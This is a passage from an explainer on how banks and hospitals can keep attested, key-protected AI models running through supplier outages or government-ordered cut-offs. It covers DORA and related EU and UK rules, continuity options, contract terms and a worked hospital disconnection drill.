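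NVIDIA's denial is probably true of the chips it has sold, but it doesn't rule out a future lock. NVIDIA signs the firmware, and if Petrie's estimate is right, it could add a run licence to an H100 in under a year. Petrie and colleagues, who want chips to be capable of enforcing rules, recommend that companies publish the code of their existing security modules, such as NVIDIA's GPU System Processor. Publishing that code would also support NVIDIA's denial, provided owners could confirm that their chips were running it.

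## What regulated deployers must do, and how they can keep a system running

NVIDIA denies that there is a hidden lock, but outsiders can't yet read the firmware to confirm this. The US government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to withdraw a model. A bank or hospital can't change either fact, but it can plan what its staff will do when a model fails to start. EU law requires banks to do this planning.

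### What DORA requires of banks

Since 17 January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has regulated how banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies use information and communication technology (ICT) services from outside suppliers. Article 3 defines ICT services as digital and data services that a user receives on an ongoing basis, including "software or firmware updates by the hardware provider". NVIDIA's driver updates, its attestation services and a model developer's key broker therefore probably all count.

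Article 28, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, says that a financial company using outside ICT services must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations.

The strictest duties apply to services that support a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances or the continuity of its services. This probably includes a fraud model that approves payments but not a chatbot that drafts internal emails. Under Article 28(8), the bank must "put in place exit strategies" for services that support critical or important functions. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house, and test the plan.

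Before signing a contract for such a service, the bank must consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable". NVIDIA fits that description because its GPUs' certificates chain only to its own root. If the supplier is outside the EU, the bank must also consider how effectively the law is enforced in the supplier's country. DORA requires the bank to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but it doesn't forbid a contract with NVIDIA.

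The contract must include a "mandatory adequate transition period" in which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's standard licence, which allows the company to suspend its software as soon as a payment is overdue. A bank whose critical functions depended on NVIDIA's attestation would probably have to negotiate other terms, which financial companies often find difficult, according to DORA's recitals. A transition clause also helps only in commercial disputes, because NVIDIA couldn't keep serving a bank if US law forbade it.

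The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires banks that test their continuity plans to consider "political risks in the ICT third-party service providers' jurisdictions, where relevant". After the withdrawal of Fable 5, a European bank that uses an American model would find it hard to argue that this scenario is irrelevant.

Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers to guarantee trades, must be able to restore critical functions within two hours. Phala's attestation outage lasted 3 hours and 21 minutes. A central counterparty that had to restart a protected model early in a similar outage would miss the two-hour limit unless it had a fallback.

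Banks must also keep a register of certificates, at least for equipment that supports critical functions, and renew certificates before they expire. A bank can't renew NVIDIA's or Intel's certificates, but it can list them in the register with their expiry dates and the company that has to renew each one.

EU authorities directly oversee the suppliers that much of the financial sector depends on. They chose these suppliers in November 2025, starting from the contract registers that financial companies keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 suppliers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no chipmaker and no dedicated AI developer. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected AI developers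 to qualify in future but gave no timetable.

An overseer can inspect a listed supplier and issue recommendations, but these powers offer limited protection against a foreign order. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that EU regulators may have limited control over cloud companies even when their European subsidiaries are on the list.

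Most failures have nothing to do with governments, so a bank is much more likely to need its exit plan after a supplier's faulty update than after a government order. Outside suppliers caused a third of the ICT failures in the first annual DORA report, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). For cyber incidents at euro area banks, EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) puts the share at about one in five, and adds that malicious actions made up a relatively small share of major incidents.

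### Duties outside EU finance

| Rule | Who has the duty | Duty that bears on a cut-off | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive, Article 21 | Larger hospitals, energy companies and other essential services | Continuity and supply-chain security | National laws were due by 17 October 2024; Germany's has applied since 6 December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
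| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 10a | Manufacturers | Warning before an interruption of supply | Since 10 January 2025 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Managing risks and reporting incidents | Since 13 July 2026 |

NIS2 requires continuity measures "such as backup management and disaster recovery". A hospital therefore has to plan for the loss of an important supplier. NIS2 is much less detailed than DORA about contracts and exit plans, and banks follow DORA where the two overlap.

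A model that reads medical scans or scores loan applications is normally high-risk under the AI Act. Its deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Staff who can overrule the model can probably also do the work without it during an outage. Developers must make high-risk systems robust, and Article 15 mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one method. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. The earlier date in the table applies to uses such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

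Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer that expects to interrupt the supply of a device must normally warn hospitals and authorities six months ahead if the interruption could seriously harm patients. It is less clear whether refusing a key for software already installed counts as interrupting supply. The six-month requirement does not apply in exceptional circumstances, which would probably include a government order that takes effect the same day.

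The British regime mainly puts duties on suppliers. The Financial Conduct Authority's notice *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four critical third parties, and says banks remain responsible for their own contingency planning. The Treasury designated five more companies on 17 November, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a chipmaker or a dedicated AI developer.

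The main guidance for British banks themselves is *SS2/21*, a statement on outsourcing from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). According to Escode's *How to meet PRA regulations when outsourcing IT*, the PRA expects a bank to plan for a "stressed exit", such as one forced by a supplier's sudden failure, before it outsources important work, and to test the plan afterwards. Escode sells services for such exits and so benefits from a strict reading, but DORA requires much the same.

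### When protecting data adds a dependency

Data protection rules can push a bank towards confidential computing, and so towards the kind of dependence that continuity rules require it to limit. The European Commission requires banks to have rules for "the encryption of data in use, where necessary". If they can't encrypt data in use, they must process it in a "separated and protected environment" or take equivalent measures.

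In December 2025, a software company asked whether DORA requires this encryption. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, rejected the question because it considered the regulation clear (*3476*). The company's uncertainty is understandable, though, because the phrase "where necessary" leaves the decision to each bank's risk assessment.

Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, acknowledges that DORA doesn't simply tell companies to deploy confidential computing. UK guidance is more explicit, according to Canonical's *Confidential computing and the new regulatory focus on data in use*, because SS2/21 refers to robust controls for data in memory. In *Confidential computing*, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) explains that the technology appeals to organisations because they lose direct control of their data when they move processing out of their own data centres.

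In GBIC and GDV's *Position paper on the implementation of DORA's Encryption in Use requirement* (2025), German banks and insurers objected that confidential computing shifts trust from the cloud company to the hardware manufacturer, "which creates new dependencies". They asked regulators to accept established measures instead, such as strict access control and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing and using cryptographic keys.

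The associations represent companies that would have to pay for the new technology, so their preference for existing measures isn't surprising. They also claimed that encryption in use was not yet feasible for generative AI. This is true of methods that compute directly on encrypted data, but confidential GPUs already existed, and Asad and Grunseid have since run a large model on them with little loss of speed. The point about dependence is stronger, because better performance doesn't change who issues the certificates.

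Better performance could increase the pressure on banks to use confidential computing. Article 6 allows a separated environment where encryption in use is "not possible", which becomes harder to claim as the technology spreads. A recital also allows other measures where encryption is too complex. A bank that wants to avoid confidential computing would be safer arguing that its risk assessment shows no need for it. The assessment can include the risk of a cut-off, because the alternative measures must ensure availability as well as confidentiality.

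The conflict is limited, however, because a bank that uses attestation only to protect its own data can relax its checks during an outage. It needs someone else's consent only when a developer controls the model's key. Neither DORA nor the British guidance requires a bank to accept developer control of the key, which is a commercial term the bank can negotiate or refuse.

### What deployers fear and what they buy

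Surveys show widespread concern about foreign control. In 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 241 chief information officers and other technology leaders in Western Europe, and 61% said geopolitics would increase their reliance on local or regional cloud companies. The German digital industry association Bitkom surveyed 604 German companies with at least 20 employees the same year, and 78% thought the country was too dependent on American cloud companies.

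Purchases had changed much less. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in July 2025 that European companies had held about 15% of the European cloud market since 2022, down from 29% in 2017. All these figures predate the withdrawal of Fable 5, so they don't measure how customers reacted to it. The survey questions were also about cloud companies in general, so the answers are weak evidence of concern about chip certificates, which many respondents may never have considered.

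The European Commission has tried to turn this concern into purchasing criteria. In October 2025, it published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a tender of its own worth up to €180 million over six years. The framework rates each bid against eight objectives, on a scale from no sovereignty to full EU control. A bid has to reach a minimum level on every objective and then receives a weighted score:

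| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environment | 5% |

The supply-chain objective covers the origin of hardware and firmware, so a European cloud company that runs American GPUs should lose points there. But it would still score 90% with half marks for supply chain and full marks for everything else. The criteria favour European operators without requiring European chips, which is probably realistic, since Europe has no large supplier of data-centre AI chips.

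The Commission proposed a wider law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June 2026. It would set four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

Commentators disagree about what the proposal would do. Tech Times claims in *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) that no American company could legally meet the framework's standards. Ströbele Romero finds in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) that the plans leave US companies a way to take part. Irion, in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), expects the proposal to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence as a question of information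 security.

Irion's analysis is the most detailed of the three and probably the best guide. Strict top levels would change little if few public purchases had to meet them. Also, the proposal is aimed at public buyers, so a private bank could keep using any cloud company its own regulator accepts.

### The options for staying online

No single measure covers every kind of cut-off, and the most complete ones usually cost the most.

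| Option | Cut-off it covers | Cut-off it doesn't cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local verification with stored data | A short outage at NVIDIA or Intel | The developer's refusal, or a long cut-off | May trust a chip after its certificate has been revoked |
| Key broker under the deployer's control | The developer's outage or refusal | NVIDIA's refusal | The developer risks losing its weights |
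| Escrowed model key | The developer's bankruptcy or long silence | An order that also binds the escrow agent | Fees, and one more place from which the key could leak |
| Second chip or cloud supplier | One company's failure | An order that binds both suppliers | Up to twice the hardware, plus repeated testing |
| Open-weight fallback | Refusal of a key or certificate | Loss of the hardware | Validation, and possibly worse answers |
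| Manual operation | Any loss of the AI system | A surge beyond staff capacity | Staff time and training |
| Domestic root of trust | A foreign issuer's refusal to vouch for chips | Loss of foreign firmware updates or spare parts | Building and securing a new authority |

Local verification with stored data is the cheapest option to start with, and it suits the short outages that deployers are most likely to face. NVIDIA provides software for this, called Trust Outpost, only under an agreement. A bank should ask whether the software keeps working after the agreement ends. If it doesn't, the stored data would help in an outage but not in a dispute with NVIDIA.

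A deployer that owns the model can easily control the key broker. When a developer owns the model, a compromise might be to put the broker in the hospital's building, with a policy that the developer signs for 60 days at a time and renews every 30 days. If the developer refused a renewal, the hospital could still restart its servers for another 30 to 60 days while it moved to another system. The developer would have to accept the same delay in cutting off a stolen or misused copy.

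An escrow agent is a neutral company that holds something valuable and hands it over if an agreed event occurs. The British regulator lists escrow as one option for continuity but does not require it, according to NCC Group's *UK PRA publishes rules for outsourcing and third-party risk management* (2021). In ordinary software escrow, the agent usually holds source code. For a protected model, it would also need the decryption key, the encrypted weights, the workload image, the reference values and permission to run a broker.

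Two parties, such as the agent and the hospital, could each hold half of the key, so that neither could decrypt the model alone. They would need to rehearse releasing the key after every new version of the model, because the old key might not decrypt it. The contract should also define precisely what triggers a release. "The broker has refused a healthy server for five days" is easy to check, while "the developer has acted unreasonably" could take months to settle.

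A second supplier gives good protection against one company's technical failure. Form3, one of the companies the UK Treasury designated in November, runs services across several cloud providers at once, according to Wraight. But a single US order could reach all the providers if they are all American. Replacing NVIDIA chips with AMD chips has the same weakness. The second system also needs regular use, since a bank that has never run its model on the other chip can't be sure the model will give the same answers there.

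An open-weight fallback model removes more outside control than any other technical option, because it needs no developer's key and can run without confidential mode. Running it that way on the hospital's own server exposes patient data only to the hospital's administrators. Doing so on a rented server exposes the data to the cloud company, which the hospital wanted confidential computing to prevent.

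Manual operation is the only option that works when every server is off. But it can become unworkable over several years without anyone noticing, if staff lose the skill or the hospital cuts their number because the AI does much of the work.

A country could have a domestic root of trust without a domestic chip. A European authority could record the public key of each imported GPU on delivery, issue its own certificate for that key and re-sign NVIDIA's reference values for firmware it had tested. A bank's verifier could then trust the authority instead of NVIDIA. Model developers would also have to accept the authority's certificates. But the authority would still learn about most stolen keys and faulty firmware from NVIDIA, and it couldn't write security fixes for the chip. The arrangement would therefore protect restarts during a long dispute but wouldn't keep the chips secure forever.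 It would also give the authority's own government a way to refuse restarts.

### When a workaround breaks the law

A measure that works technically may still be illegal, depending on whom the order binds. If US law only forbids the developer from releasing new keys, a European hospital that keeps its decrypted copy running is probably not breaking the law, although its contract may require it to stop. If the United States has sanctioned the hospital, an American supplier can't legally send it a driver, and a reseller that passes one on may also break the law. US law can also penalise a foreign company that causes an American one to violate sanctions.

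Escrow can have the same problem. If the model's weights are export-controlled, an agent that hands over the key may need a licence, even if both parties signed the escrow contract years earlier. An agent in the EU is less exposed to US orders than one in New York, but it is still exposed if the technology remains subject to US export rules.

The EU has a blocking statute that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but it covers only the laws listed in its annex, mainly US measures against Cuba and Iran. A bank shouldn't assume that the statute would protect a supplier that ignored other US orders. EU sanctions bind European companies directly, and they led Microsoft to cut off Nayara.

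Lawyers should therefore review each workaround before an emergency and decide whether staff may use it at once or need approval first. An engineer trying to restart the model at night shouldn't have to decide whether a workaround counts as an export.

### How a hospital can prepare

Suppose a hospital uses a protected model to help read 270 chest scans a day. It has two servers in its own building, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and either server can handle the full load. A foreign developer controls the key broker and releases the key at every start.

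Medical equipment needs more care than most business software. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek, who works for DigiCert, a seller of certificates and attestation services, recommends releasing the key only after attestation succeeds. But he warns that a diagnostic model in an MRI scanner could be a safety hazard if it "goes dark" after suspected tampering. The check should therefore happen at start-up and between procedures, and the scanner should have a safe reduced mode.

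The same slides advertise a "kill switch" that revokes the keys and instantly takes the model offline, and that an operator can also trigger from a dashboard. A hospital that bought such a product would have to confirm that nobody could use the switch while a patient was in the scanner.

#### The inventory

The hospital starts by listing everything its servers need from outside. The documentation may be incomplete, so the staff should also record the servers' network connections during a restart.

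| Dependency | Who controls it | When the hospital needs it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Developer | Every start | Escrow, if the contract allows it |
| GPU certificate status | NVIDIA | Every start | Stored answer, if the developer's policy accepts it |
| CPU verification data | Intel | Every start | Local cache, for up to 30 days |
| Workload image | Developer | When no local copy exists | Signed copy on a hospital disk |
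| Reference values for a new driver | NVIDIA, then the developer | After an update | The old driver, for a limited time |
| Replacement GPU | NVIDIA and its resellers | After a hardware failure | The second server |
| Approval as a medical device | Manufacturer and its certifier | Before clinical use | Another approved product |

The last row rules out some simple fallbacks. In EU law, software that helps diagnose patients is normally a medical device, so staff can't just download an open-weight model and use it on patients. A hospital may make a device for its own use only under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs. National authorities can grant exceptions for public health, but probably not within hours of an outage starting. The hospital's best technical fallback is therefore a second approved product, ideally one that runs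 without an outside key.

The second server already provides some protection. If each server restarts at random once every 60 days on average, the chance that both restart during an 18-day refusal of the key is:

(1 − e^(−18/60))² ≈ 7%

With one server, the chance of losing the model would be 26%. But a power cut or an urgent security update could restart both servers together, so the hospital should put them on separate power supplies and never update both on the same day.

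#### The contract

In the division of responsibilities that NVIDIA recommends, the data owner accepts the business risk but has no access to the model's key. The contract is the hospital's main chance to correct this imbalance. It should ask for:

- a closed list of reasons for refusing the key, such as non-payment after a warning, proven theft or a legal order
- at least 90 days' notice of termination, during which the broker keeps releasing the key
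- acceptance of stored certificate answers for seven days if NVIDIA or Intel can't be reached
- approval or rejection of an urgent security update within three days
- escrow of the key and everything else needed to run the model
- prompt news of any government order, if the law allows the developer to share it
- permission to disconnect the system for a test twice a year

A hospital that rents its servers should also ask the cloud company what it reports to NVIDIA, now that NVIDIA plans to require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Seyfferth (2026) gives tenants similar advice in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*.

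Most of these terms require the developer to act later, and a government could forbid that. Local copies, a loaded second server and an approved fallback are already in place at the hospital when such an order arrives, so a hospital with a limited budget should pay for those before it pays for stronger terms.

#### The disconnection drill

The hospital needs to test the plan because a list of stored files can't show whether the server will use them. It runs the drill on one server on a quiet weekday and keeps the other connected for urgent cases.

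1. Staff block the server's connections to NVIDIA, Intel and the developer, and leave the model running for 24 hours. It should continue to read scans.
2. They restart the server with the connections still blocked. They record whether the model starts, the exact error if it doesn't, and how long the team takes to find the cause.
3. They restore one connection at a time, restarting after each, to learn which missing answer prevents a start.
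4. They repeat the restart with an outside service that accepts the connection but never replies, since some programs handle this worse than a dead network.
5. The radiologists work for a full day without the model, then for another day with the fallback product.
6. Staff reconnect the server, confirm the model's version and run a set of old scans with known results before using it on patients again.

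Under the developer's standard policy, the model should fail to start in step 2. The hospital then knows how it would lose the model and can ask the developer to change the policy. If the model does start, that is worth investigating, because the server might have kept a key it was supposed to discard.

The day without the model tests the staff. Suppose the hospital has five radiologists, each of whom reads 60 scans a day with the model and 48 without it. Their capacity falls from 300 scans a day to 240, which is 30 fewer than arrive:

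backlog = (scans per day − manual capacity) × days

After 18 days, 540 scans would be waiting. Once the model was running again, the team could clear 30 of them a day and would need another 18 days to catch up. The hospital could read urgent scans first, but a patient with an unsuspected tumour might be near the end of the queue.

To avoid the backlog, the hospital needs enough extra staff to read 30 scans a day, about two-thirds of one radiologist's workload. It could arrange this in advance with a neighbouring hospital, provided that hospital doesn't depend on the same model. If both were customers of the same developer, they could need extra staff on the same day, and the agreement would fail.
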